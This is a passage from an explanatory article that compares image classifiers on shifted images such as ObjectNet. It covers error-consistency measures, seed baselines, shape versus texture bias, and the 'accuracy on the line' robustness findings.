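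Xu, Bikakis and colleagues also compare the mix of wrong labels that each model gives for each true class. The models don't need to have seen the same images, so this comparison can be used on old results for which only summary tables survive. But their formula weights each class by its raw number of errors, so the distance grows when the models make more errors, even if the mix of wrong labels stays the same, which is the problem κ was meant to reduce.

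For larger groups of models, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) calculates the chance that two models picked at random give an image the same label, then adjusts it for the lowest possible agreement. That minimum is zero whenever there are at least as many classes as models, so the adjustment has no effect with eight models and ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The measure also does not correct for accuracy.

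### Comparing probabilities

Classifiers normally convert their class scores into probabilities. If we compare only labels, two models that answer "mug" with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.51 look identical. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) devised a measure called CAPA that takes these probabilities into account. They developed it for language models answering multiple-choice questions but also give a version for classification.

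CAPA keeps the form of κ and changes both of its ingredients. For observed agreement, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each class, adds up the products and averages the result over all images. This is how often the models would agree if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities. For expected agreement, let a and b be the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct class, and C the number of classes. Then

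expected agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) / (C − 1).

The division by C − 1 assumes that independent models spread their wrong answers evenly over all the wrong classes.

Goel and colleagues illustrate this with two images and two classes. One model gives the first class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 on the two images, and the other gives it 0.7 and 0.6. The first class is correct for the first image only. Both models are therefore right on the first image and wrong on the second, so κ is 1. CAPA's observed agreement is 0.61 and its expected agreement is about 0.51, so CAPA is only 0.21.

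That low value is partly due to the models' uncertainty rather than any difference between them. Suppose a two-class model is right on 80% of images and always gives its answer a probability of 0.99. Its CAPA with itself is 0.94. If it gives the same answers with a probability of 0.8, that falls to 0.26. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that CAPA reaches 1 only as the probabilities approach certainty, but they don't consider this a flaw. It is a serious complication for shifted images, because a model may become less confident on them, and CAPA would then fall even between identical copies.

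Testers can avoid this by giving each model's chosen label a probability of 1, which Goel and colleagues allow when probabilities are unavailable. CAPA then compares labels, including wrong ones. In the worked example with 1,000 classes, CAPA is 0.46 on the familiar images and 0.47 on the shifted ones, while raw label disagreement more than doubles. The assumption that errors are evenly spread is still doubtful for ImageNet, where a model that misses one breed of dog will probably name another. Two unrelated models will therefore often make the same mistake, and CAPA will count it as similarity beyond chance.

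Another option is Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) uses it to compare eight image classifiers. Goel and colleagues point out that the divergence does not adjust for accuracy. Highly accurate models put most of their probability on the correct class, so they look similar for that reason alone.

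### How precisely κ can be measured

Any κ comes from a limited sample of images, and another sample would give a somewhat different value. Researchers often reported κ without a margin of error until Klein and colleagues showed how to calculate one by bootstrapping. The tester draws N images at random from a test set of N, allowing repeats, keeps the two models' results on each image together, and recalculates κ. After thousands of repetitions, the range containing the middle 95% of the κ values serves as the margin of error.

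In simulations with a true κ of 0.5, the 95% range spanned about 0.2 even with 400 images. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 images and accuracy around 75%, and no higher than 90%. With few images and very high accuracy, one of the models makes no errors in some of the random draws. Each of these draws gives a κ of 0, which pulls the estimate down.

They then re-examined the 52 networks that Geirhos and colleagues had compared with people on 17 image sets in 2021. People were still clearly more consistent with each other than with the networks. But every network's range overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking, so many of the reported differences between networks could be due to chance.

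ObjectNet is large enough to avoid most of this problem. The width of the range shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of images, so a width of 0.2 at 400 images becomes about 0.03 for the 18,574 photographs in the classes shared with ImageNet. For a single class of 160 photographs, the width would be about 0.3, which is too wide for most comparisons.

To test whether one pair of models is more consistent than another, testers should bootstrap the difference between the two pairs' κ values, using the same random draw of images for both. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares 45 models with people, notes that this is more precise than checking whether separate ranges for the two values overlap. An image that is hard for every model affects both values, and much of that effect cancels out in the difference.

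### Matched accuracy and the seed baseline

Bootstrapping shows how much κ depends on the choice of images, but not how much it depends on randomness in training. Training starts from random weights and usually goes through the images in a random order, so two networks with the same architecture, data and recipe will make somewhat different errors if they are trained with different random seeds. The difference between them is the seed baseline. If a ResNet and a vision transformer differ no more than two ResNets that differ only in their seeds, their disagreement is not evidence of different inductive biases.

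Meding and colleagues made such a comparison on ImageNet, starting from a ResNet-18 and usually changing one thing at a time, such as the initial weights, the order of the images, the optimiser or the architecture. Merely letting the graphics processors calculate in a slightly unpredictable way affected κ about as much as changing the architecture did. The networks' accuracies ranged from 65.87% to 71.47%. Even that modest gap limits κ to 0.87 for the two networks at the extremes, so it matters that the networks being compared have closely matched accuracies.

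The accuracies need to match on the shifted set as well as the familiar one, which is harder to arrange. EVA-CLIP and AIMv2 tie on ImageNet but are about three points apart on ObjectNet, which caps their κ there at 0.93. Researchers can sometimes get a closer match by using a smaller version of the stronger model or a copy saved earlier in its training, but they are then comparing a different network.

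To show that a shift exposes different inductive biases, researchers need to compare three kinds of pairs on both familiar and shifted images: two ResNets with different seeds, two transformers with different seeds, and a ResNet with a transformer. In a hypothetical case where all the models are equally accurate, the same-architecture pairs have a κ of 0.70 on familiar images and the mixed pair has 0.65. On shifted images, the mixed pair falls to 0.40. If the same-architecture pairs fall to 0.45, the gap is still 0.05, and the shift provides no new evidence that the architectures differ. If they fall only to 0.60, the gap grows to 0.20, which random variation between training runs doesn't explain well.

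Such baselines are hard to obtain for the largest models, because developers usually release the result of only one training run and few others can afford to repeat it. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* uses a cheaper substitute, dividing the disagreement between families of networks by the disagreement within them. It attributes a ratio above 1 to architecture. But its families contain networks of different sizes, such as the small and large versions of MobileNetV3, rather than copies trained from different seeds. Differences in size and accuracy therefore add to the disagreement within a family, which could hide a difference between architectures.

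## The case that shifted images expose different inductive biases

As the stars and moons illustrated, several rules can work equally well on familiar images. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that this problem, called underspecification, is common throughout modern machine learning. Supporters of the inductive-bias reading hold that a network's architecture, objective and optimiser help determine which of these rules it learns.

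The group's simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the average number of days they stay infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 and D is 10 days, but also if β is 0.4 and D is 5 days. Both versions fit the early counts, yet about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first version and about 15% in the second.

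Models can also fail because the wrong rule fits the training data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. Any model that made full use of those photographs would use the ink, so they would all fail in the same way once the ink was gone. If the problem is underspecification, however, equally good models should fail in different ways.

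### Fifty copies of one network

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The networks' accuracies on the validation set were almost identical, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated images from ImageNet-C, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, about 20 times as large. A network's ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the distorted images.

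Accuracy on ObjectNet varied much less, averaging 25.9% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, but the networks often gave different answers. The group ran the same test on BiT, a larger ResNet pretrained on 300 million images. They adapted it to ImageNet 30 times with different seeds and starting weights for the last stage.

| Average disagreement between two copies | ImageNet | ImageNet, classes shared with ObjectNet | ObjectNet |
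|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16.0% | 24.5% | 50.9% |
| BiT | 6.4% | 9.4% | 25.3% |

These figures must refer to labels rather than correctness. Two networks that are each right on 25.9% of images can differ in correctness on at most 51.8%, so a figure of 50.9% would mean they were almost never both right about the same image.

Most of the increase in disagreement comes from lower accuracy. Dividing disagreement by the error rate, the correction credited to Fort and colleagues, gives a ratio of 0.66 for the ResNet-50s on ImageNet and 0.69 on ObjectNet. For BiT, the ratio rises from 0.46 to 0.53. The result on pixelated images is better evidence of underspecification because the copies differ in accuracy on those images.

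D'Amour and colleagues apply the term "inductive bias" to trained networks, and say that their copies of ResNet-50 have different ones. In the narrower sense used here, the copies all have the same inductive bias, because they share an architecture, an objective and an optimiser. The experiment shows that several rules fit ImageNet and that chance partly determines which one a network learns. So if a ResNet-50 and a transformer disagreed on half of ObjectNet, they would disagree no more than two ResNet-50s do.

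### A two-class example

Suppose a training set contains only steel kettles and wicker baskets, so shape and texture both predict the label perfectly. Model A learns to classify by shape and model B by texture, and nothing in the training images favours one cue over the other. The table shows how both models do on four test sets with equal numbers of kettles and baskets.

| Test images | Accuracy of A (shape) | Accuracy of B (texture) | Disagreement |
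|---|---|---|---|
| Steel kettles and wicker baskets | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Either shape in either material, at random | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Shapes scrambled at random, original materials | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Wicker kettles and steel baskets | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Taken alone, the first two rows show only that A is more robust than B to this shift. A is more robust because it uses shape, so the robustness gap comes from the models' different biases. The inductive-bias and robustness readings can therefore sometimes both be true.

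The third row helps to separate them, because a model that was more robust in general would stay ahead when the shapes are scrambled, and here the order reverses. EVA-CLIP and AIMv2 show a milder reversal, with EVA-CLIP doing better on ObjectNet and AIMv2 on sketches. Error consistency would not show the difference between A and B at all, because one of the two is perfect on each shifted set, which makes κ equal to 0.

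### Images whose shape and texture conflict

The wicker kettles in the last row are cue-conflict images. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made such images to find out which cue convolutional neural networks (CNNs) rely on more. They selected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, covering 16 broad categories such as cat, bottle and truck, and 48 pictures of textures, using only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. They combined these into 1,280 images, including a cat with elephant skin, using a style-transfer algorithm, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another.

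People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, then a flash of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 category icons. The researchers told them there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, the researchers grouped ImageNet's 1,000 classes into the same 16 categories.

The score is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. If 200 of a network's answers match the shape, 600 match the texture and 480 match neither, its score is 200 / 800, or 25%. The other 480 answers don't count, and there may be many like them because many of the images were hard for both people and networks.

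People had a shape share of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. All four networks classified by texture more often than by shape. Their shape shares differed by up to 26 points, although all four are convolutional and trained on ImageNet.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape share of 81%. The architecture was unchanged, so the preference for texture is not built into it. The retrained network was also more accurate under most kinds of distortion. However, *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 ResNet-50s and found that shape preference alone does not predict how well a network generalises.

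The same experiments indicate how underspecified ImageNet is. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a top-5 accuracy of 92.9%. The network trained on repainted pictures scored 82.6% on normal photographs, without having trained on any. A modified ResNet-50 restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show an object's outline, scored 70.0%. Shape and texture each give fairly high accuracy on ImageNet, but neither alone matched the ordinary network. ImageNet's training images are therefore less ambiguous than the kettles and baskets, where either cue alone gives a perfect score.

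### Removing a cue instead of contradicting it

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the cue-conflict images did not test the networks fairly. The texture pictures carried colours and bits of outline as well as texture. The algorithm also painted texture over the background, so texture took up more of the image than shape did. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape. More fundamentally, a network may classify an image by the more conspicuous of two conflicting cues even if it doesn't need that cue to classify ordinary photographs.

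They therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept. To reduce texture, they smoothed surfaces while preserving edges. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid of squares and shuffled them. A 3-by-3 grid mainly destroys the overall outline, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up the parts of an object. Twenty people did the same task, this time choosing from written category names.

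| | Accuracy on original images | Kept after smoothing | Kept after 3-by-3 shuffle | Kept after 6-by-6 shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.9% | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 95.4% | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 93.1% | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| EfficientNetV2 (convolutional) | 93.2% | 89.7% | 92.6% | 42.3% |
| ConvNeXt (convolutional) | 93.4% | 91.0% | 93.8% | 60.6% |
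| ViT (transformer) | 92.9% | 92.1% | 93.0% | 63.6% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 93.6% | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% |

The last column is hard to reconcile with a network that relies mainly on texture. The basic ResNet-50 lost almost three-quarters of its accuracy, even though each square in the 6-by-6 grid is about 37 pixels wide and keeps its surface pattern. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network depends mostly on local shape, meaning the contours of an object's parts.

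However, shuffling was a stronger treatment than smoothing. According to the group's measurements at nearly the same settings, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only 18% of the edge structure. This difference partly explains the gap between 79.5% and 27.6%. Smoothing reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by a fifth and people's by only 2%, so this network still depends on texture more than people do. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the squares, and some modern training methods remove pieces of the training images, which may prepare a network for shuffled pictures.

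The reanalysis weakens the claim that convolution makes networks favour texture, but not the broader claim that shifted images expose different inductive biases. EfficientNetV2 and ConvNeXt are similar in size and almost equally accurate on the original images, yet ConvNeXt keeps 18 points more of its accuracy after the 6-by-6 shuffle. Both are convolutional, so convolution alone cannot explain the difference. Changing the training method for ResNet-50 had an even larger effect than the gap between these two networks.

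### Model families at similar accuracy

*Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021) compared a ResNet with four vision transformers on cue-conflict images. The transformers chose shape more often and had higher error consistency with people. But the ResNet was closer to people in how often it mistook each of the 16 categories for each of the other 15. Further training on altered images, such as blurred, noisy and recoloured ones, increased the shape preference of both kinds of network but lowered the ResNet's error consistency with people, so a stronger preference for shape evidently doesn't always bring more human-like mistakes. The study did not match the networks' ImageNet accuracies and included only one ResNet, so its results don't show that architecture caused these differences.

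*ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2023) compares more closely matched models. It pairs ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, with a vision transformer of about the same size. In one pair, both models were trained on class labels (supervised training). In the other, both were trained on images with text, as CLIP is.

| | ConvNeXt, supervised | Transformer, supervised | ConvNeXt, CLIP | Transformer, CLIP |
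|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 85.5% | 85.5% | 66.3% | 67.0% |
| Accuracy on images enlarged threefold | 68.5% | 54.8% | 33.3% | 36.1% |
| Accuracy at half the usual resolution | 78.1% | 69.5% | 51.5% | 39.1% |
| Accuracy on computer-generated scenes | 32.2% | 29.4% | 27.0% | 25.2% |
| Shape share on cue-conflict images | 33.3% | 39.8% | 45.9% | 46.4% |

The supervised pair is the best evidence here that shifted images expose different inductive biases. The two networks tie on ImageNet but are almost 14 points apart when the same photographs are enlarged threefold and cropped to the centre. In the CLIP pair the transformer is slightly ahead, so the effect of architecture depends on how the network was trained. ConvNeXt's advantage at low resolution is more consistent, since it appears in both pairs.

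Shape preference also depends on training. Among the largest supervised models, the transformer has a shape share of 57.1% and ConvNeXt 41.3%. Among the largest CLIP models, ConvNeXt has the higher share, at 67.0% compared with 58.5% for the transformer. The two architectures had similar average accuracy on the usual shifted sets, which in this study did not include ObjectNet.

The comparison between supervised and CLIP models is harder to interpret because their ImageNet accuracies differ by about 18 points. Vishniakov and colleagues divide each model's error rate on photographs with unusual features, such as an odd pose or a partly hidden object, by its error rate on all of ImageNet. They report that the CLIP models do better on this measure, with an average ratio of 1.19 for the CLIP transformer and 1.45 for the supervised one. But a high overall error rate leaves less room for the ratio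 to rise, and the CLIP transformer's is 33%. It gets about 39% of the unusual photographs wrong, while the supervised transformer gets about 21% wrong.

The original CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), avoids this problem by comparing its best model with a ResNet-101 that has the same ImageNet accuracy. It tests CLIP on seven naturally shifted sets, including ObjectNet. The CLIP models, which were not trained on ImageNet's labels, shrank the usual gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on shifted images by up to 75%.

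Part of that advantage comes from the readout. The researchers kept CLIP's network fixed and fitted a new linear readout to its representations of the ImageNet training images. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but ObjectNet accuracy fell by 3.8 points. The paper also leaves open whether CLIP's robustness comes from its large and varied training data or from learning from text, and only the second would count as an inductive bias here.

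### Beyond the seed baseline

All these comparisons use one trained copy of each network, so they lack a seed baseline. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) provides one for ImageNet. It compared a ResNet-50 with dozens of other models, all between 74% and 78% accurate, and counted the images that only one model of each pair got right. The count was lowest for a copy with different starting weights. It was higher for models with different training settings, then different architectures, then different objectives, and highest for models trained on other large data sets. On familiar images, changing the architecture or objective therefore affects which images a model gets right more than changing the seed does.

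The case still needs the same comparison on shifted images. A ResNet and a transformer of matching accuracy would have to exceed the seed baseline of about 50% by a wider margin on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

Two models' scores on a shifted image set could also differ because of the classes it contains rather than the shift. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that a CLIP model did better than their ResNet-50 on ImageNet's human-made objects but worse on its animals and other natural classes. ObjectNet contains only household objects, so CLIP might beat an equally accurate ResNet there even on ordinary photographs.

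Even a difference well beyond the seed baseline would not show which bias caused it. Texture is a doubtful explanation for failures on ObjectNet, because turning a mug upside down changes its outline but not its glaze. A network that relies on texture might well handle this better than one that learned the shape of upright mugs. To attribute the failures to texture bias, researchers would need networks that differ in this bias but were trained with matched recipes. The texture-biased network would also have to fail mainly on objects made of unusual materials, rather than on objects in unusual poses.

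## The case that the disagreement mostly reflects robustness

A network that beats another on ObjectNet has usually beaten it on ImageNet too. Supporters of the robustness reading therefore think that a score on unfamiliar images mainly reflects how good a model is overall, and reveals little about whether it recognises objects differently from other models.

Much of the evidence comes from *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), which tested 204 pretrained ImageNet models under 213 conditions and collected about a billion predictions. The models included 78 standard ones, from AlexNet to EfficientNet, trained only on the usual ImageNet training set with no special steps to make them robust. Another 86 had been modified or trained in ways meant to improve robustness, and 30 had been trained on far more data.

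### A straight line through the standard models

For each shifted set, the researchers plotted each model's shifted accuracy against its familiar accuracy. The standard models fell close to a straight line. The share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounted for, called r², was 1.00 for ImageNetV2 and 0.95 for ObjectNet. The ObjectNet plot used only the 113 shared classes for both accuracies. Changing the architecture did not substantially improve robustness beyond what the change in familiar accuracy would predict.

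The axes do not show ordinary percentages. Taori and colleagues first transform each accuracy x into

logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)),

the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. Going from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5, from 1 to 1.5. The same step from 90% leads only to 93.1%, since it raises the odds from 9 to 13.5. Without some such stretching, a straight line would eventually predict accuracies above 100%.

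On these axes, small differences in accuracy between good models can grow under a shift. If a shift divides every model's odds of being correct by six, a model with 80% accuracy on the familiar set goes from odds of 4 to 0.67, which is 40% accuracy. A model with 90% falls to 60%. The gap between them doubles from 10 points to 20, although both models are exactly on the line. A one-point gap between models at 85% and 86% also grows to about two points. Some of the wide gaps on shifted sets may therefore be magnified versions of gaps on the familiar set.

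This can't explain why two models with the same accuracy on familiar images differ. The supervised ConvNeXt and vision transformer that tied on ImageNet were almost 14 points apart on enlarged photographs. Even on ObjectNet, an r² of 0.95 leaves 5% of the variance in scores unexplained. If the standard models' ObjectNet scores had a standard deviation of 8 points, for example, they would typically fall nearly 2 points from the line.

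### Effective robustness

To separate robustness from general quality, Taori and colleagues measure how far a model is above or below the line. They call this effective robustness:

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(familiar accuracy),

where β(x) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a model with familiar accuracy x. They fit the line to the standard models only, so a typical standard model has an effective robustness of about zero.

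The paper lists exact scores for ImageNetV2 but only plots individual models' scores for ObjectNet, so this example uses ImageNetV2. NoisyStudent, a network trained with 300 million extra images, scores 88.3% on ImageNet. A model on the line with that score would get 79.7% on ImageNetV2. NoisyStudent gets 80.8%, so its effective robustness is 1.1 points. The calculation for ObjectNet is the same. On the made-up line above, a model that scored 80% on ImageNet and 45% on ObjectNet would have an effective robustness of 5 points.

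A model can also rise above the line by getting worse. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) point out in *Accuracy on the Line* that this happens when a model answers at random on some images. If the model with scores of 90% and 60% guessed on half the images, its scores would drop to about 45% and 30%. The made-up line predicts only 12% for a model with 45%, so its effective robustness would be 18 points. For this reason, Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, which is the treated model's shifted accuracy minus the original model's, or −30 points in this example.

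### Treatments that failed to help

The 86 treated models included networks trained on distorted images, networks trained on adversarial examples (images altered slightly to fool them) and networks with modified architectures. Hardly any rose noticeably above the line on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. One treatment, DeepAugment, creates training images by altering the internals of another network that redraws pictures. Combined with a second treatment, it gave one network an effective robustness of 11.2 points on the paintings and other renditions in ImageNet-R, but DeepAugment gave none on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

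The testbed also included the ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures, which classifies cue-conflict images mostly by shape, unlike an ordinary ResNet-50. On ImageNetV2 its effective robustness was 1.4 points and the ordinary network's was −0.8, so the two were only about two points apart relative to the line. A supporter of the robustness reading can cite this as evidence that shifted accuracy reveals little about which cues a network uses. It also suggests that two networks close to the line may use quite different cues.

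Robustness does not seem to be a single quality that carries over from one shift to another. Among models other than the standard ones, effective robustness on ObjectNet had a correlation of only 0.06 with effective robustness on computer-made distortions, and −0.19 with effective robustness on adversarial examples. The general quality that the robustness reading requires must therefore be accuracy on familiar images. The differences that remain after accounting for that accuracy depend on the kind of shift, as one would expect if models relied on different cues.

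### How widely the line holds

Miller and colleagues looked for the same linear trend in more than 3,000 trained models and found it well beyond ImageNet. Many of their tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes. The line's R² was 0.997 for models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version, and 0.984 for models trained on satellite images and tested on pictures from later years. Changing a network's size, training time or number of training images moved it along the line but not off it.

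On CIFAR-10, much older methods also fell on the line, including random forests, which take a vote among many decision trees, and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which find the most similar training images and copy their labels. A nearest-neighbour classifier surely doesn't recognise a ship the way a ResNet does, yet both fall on the line. Sharing a line is therefore poor evidence that two models have learned the same rules.

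A simple mathematical model by Miller and colleagues shows why. It represents two classes as round clouds of points in d dimensions, and a classifier as a flat boundary between them. The shift scales the distance between the clouds' centres by a factor α, widens the clouds by a factor γ, and pushes the centres in a random direction. When d is large, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly parallel to any given boundary, so the push hardly changes which side a point falls on. The other two changes affect all classifiers alike. After a probit transformation, which stretches accuracies much as the logit does, shifted accuracy is approximately α/γ times familiar accuracy, and departures from this relationship shrink in proportion to 1/√d.

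This argument holds even if the classifiers differ from one another. Two equally accurate boundaries tilted in different directions can misclassify different points and still fall at the same place on the line. But the shift must be unrelated to the directions the classifiers use. Models can depart from the line when the shift is chosen to exploit a particular model's weakness, as with adversarial examples. Results on ImageNet-A, which contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong, also depart from a single line. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than the ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while among stronger models each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A.

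The linear trend also fails for some shifts that weren't designed to fool a model. When Miller and colleagues added ordinary random noise to CIFAR-10 images, R² fell to 0.44, but it was 0.93 for noise whose pattern of variation matched that of the images. Their mathematical model had suggested this difference. The worst case was tumour detection in tissue samples, with shifted images from a hospital not represented in training. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar samples scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new ones. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this variation.

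D'Amour and colleagues found a similar contrast among the copies of ResNet-50 they trained, whose accuracies varied far more on pixelated images than on ObjectNet. The robustness reading therefore explains accuracy on ObjectNet much better than it explains accuracy on some artificial distortions.

### Whether disagreement follows a line too

Because accuracy alone puts only loose limits on disagreement, a trend in accuracy can't show whether two models fail on the same images.

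Defenders of the robustness reading can reply by citing *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), which measured how often pairs of networks gave an image the same label, not just how often both were right or both wrong. The paper plotted agreement on shifted images against agreement on familiar ones, using probit axes. Agreement followed a line where accuracy did, with nearly the same slope and intercept, but not elsewhere.

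| Familiar and shifted images | Accuracy: slope, intercept | Accuracy: R² | Agreement: slope, intercept | Agreement: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and ImageNetV2 | 0.946, −0.309 | 0.997 | 0.972, −0.274 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10, clear and foggy | 0.834, −0.228 | 0.995 | 0.870, −0.239 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, earlier and later years | 0.952, −0.163 | 0.998 | 0.954, −0.121 | 0.995 |
| Wildlife photographs, old and new camera sites | 0.700, −0.037 | 0.738 | 0.411, −0.094 | 0.424 |
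| Tissue samples, old and new hospitals | 0.373, 0.046 | 0.263 | 0.381, 0.075 | 0.226 |

Suppose two networks give the same label to 80% of ImageNet images. The probit of 0.80 is 0.842, so the agreement line for ImageNetV2 gives 0.972 × 0.842 − 0.274 = 0.544, or 71% agreement. Disagreement should therefore rise from 20% to about 29%, and this prediction requires no knowledge of either network's architecture.

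If the shift exposed hidden differences between convolutional networks and transformers, pairs with one of each should agree less on shifted images than the line predicts. Baek and colleagues included both kinds of network and found that pairs with different architectures followed the same line as the rest. So did pairs of checkpoints from a single training run. On ImageNetV2, the line's R² is 0.993, so few mixed pairs could fall far below it.

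This is good evidence that testing on ImageNetV2 adds little to what we can learn about disagreement from familiar images, but it doesn't show that the networks have the same inductive bias. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that models with different architectures or objectives already differ more on ImageNet than copies with different seeds do. If disagreement on the shifted set is predictable from disagreement on ImageNet, that difference would carry over. Networks can also give the same label while representing the image differently.

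The agreement result also suggests that networks have something in common. For random forests, nearest neighbours and other older methods, accuracy under simulated fog followed the same line as for networks, but agreement between pairs of models of the same kind followed a different line. If the accuracy and agreement lines match only for neural networks, then networks may share a bias that the older methods lack, even if they differ in other ways.

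The copies of ResNet-50 allow a rough check on ObjectNet, which was not one of the eight main shifts that Baek and colleagues tested. On the classes shared with ObjectNet, two copies gave the same label to 75.5% of ImageNet images and 49.1% of ObjectNet images. Their accuracy on ObjectNet was 25.9%. If they had lost the 40 to 45 points that Barbu and colleagues reported for models of the time, their ImageNet accuracy on these classes would have been 66% to 71%. Given the copies' 75.5% agreement on ImageNet, a probit line with a slope of 1 through those accuracies predicts 31% to 36% agreement on ObjectNet, which is lower than the observed 49.1%.

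The copies agreed much more than that. One possible reason is clutter, since several copies may all name the lamp next to the mug. The estimate suggests that 51% disagreement on ObjectNet is less than the fall in accuracy would predict. It also suggests that the agreement line doesn't hold there in its usual form, so we can't use the line to predict how much a ResNet and a transformer should disagree on ObjectNet.

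### Models trained on other data

The clearest exceptions to the accuracy line are models trained on images from outside ImageNet. In the testbed of Taori and colleagues, training on more data was the only treatment that improved robustness on several natural shifts, though not reliably. Networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures had an effective robustness of about 1.5 points on ImageNetV2, while one trained on 300 million images collected by Google had an effective robustness of −0.2 points. The amount of data does not seem to be the main factor. Networks trained on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet were less accurate, but their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not change.

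CLIP models are further above the line, and researchers still dispute why. Part of their apparent advantage may depend on the choice of ImageNet as the familiar set. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models generally looked more robust on ImageNetV2 when the horizontal axis showed ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust when it showed accuracy on held-out YFCC images.

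In a made-up case, model A is trained on ImageNet and scores 70% on ImageNet images and 50% on YFCC images. Model B is trained on YFCC and scores 50% on ImageNet images and 70% on YFCC images. Both score 55% on a shifted set. If ImageNet is the reference, B looks more robust, because a model that scores 50% there would usually do worse on the shifted set than one that scores 70%. If YFCC is the reference, A looks more robust for the same reason. A model tends to look robust when the reference set doesn't match its training data.

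Shi and colleagues therefore predict shifted accuracy from both familiar accuracies, x and y, at once:

logit(predicted accuracy) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b,

where w₁, w₂ and b are numbers fitted to a large group of models. This replaces the line with a plane. They tested it on 148 models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or a mixture of the two. With CIFAR-10 as the only reference, the ImageNet models had an average effective robustness of 3.9 points on CIFAR-10.2. With both references it was 0.6. They report that the advantage of CLIP-like models over ImageNet models shrinks in the same way.

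However, this correction could remove too much. Broad training data may teach a model something that helps on both the second reference set and the shifted set, and the correction then includes this benefit in ordinary familiar accuracy. If a model lies on the plane, its accuracy on the shifted set is predictable from its two familiar scores, but the rules it learned may still differ from those of nearby models.

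### When better models do worse

Accuracy on shifted data can even fall as accuracy on familiar data rises. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which carry no useful information about the class, can be enough to cause this negative correlation. For linear classifiers, they also proved conditions under which this combination produces a large error on shifted data. Shortcut features can also cause a negative correlation by overshadowing the more complex features that actually identify the class.

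Doctors' ink marks on photographs of skin lesions show how a shortcut could make accuracy on familiar images favour the wrong models. Among models trained on such photographs, those that relied most on the ink might score highest on familiar images and lowest on unmarked skin. ObjectNet's designers also tried to remove shortcuts, in their case the usual rooms and poses, yet standard models with higher accuracy on familiar images still tended to score higher on ObjectNet. Either these cues mattered less than the designers supposed, or better models had improved at recognising the objects themselves as well as at using the cues.

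Recent large models have made the exceptions more common. The nine encoders compared in *DINOv3* are within 4.5 points of one another on ImageNet but spread over nearly 26 points on ObjectNet. On logit axes, a line with a slope of 1 would give an ObjectNet spread of only about 10 points at that level of accuracy. Covering the whole spread would require a slope of about 3, and even that line could not separate EVA-CLIP from AIMv2, which tie on ImageNet but not on ObjectNet. The nine encoders trained on different data with different objectives, so ImageNet accuracy is a much weaker guide to their ObjectNet scores than it was for the 78 standard models of 2020.

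## The case that image difficulty drives the result

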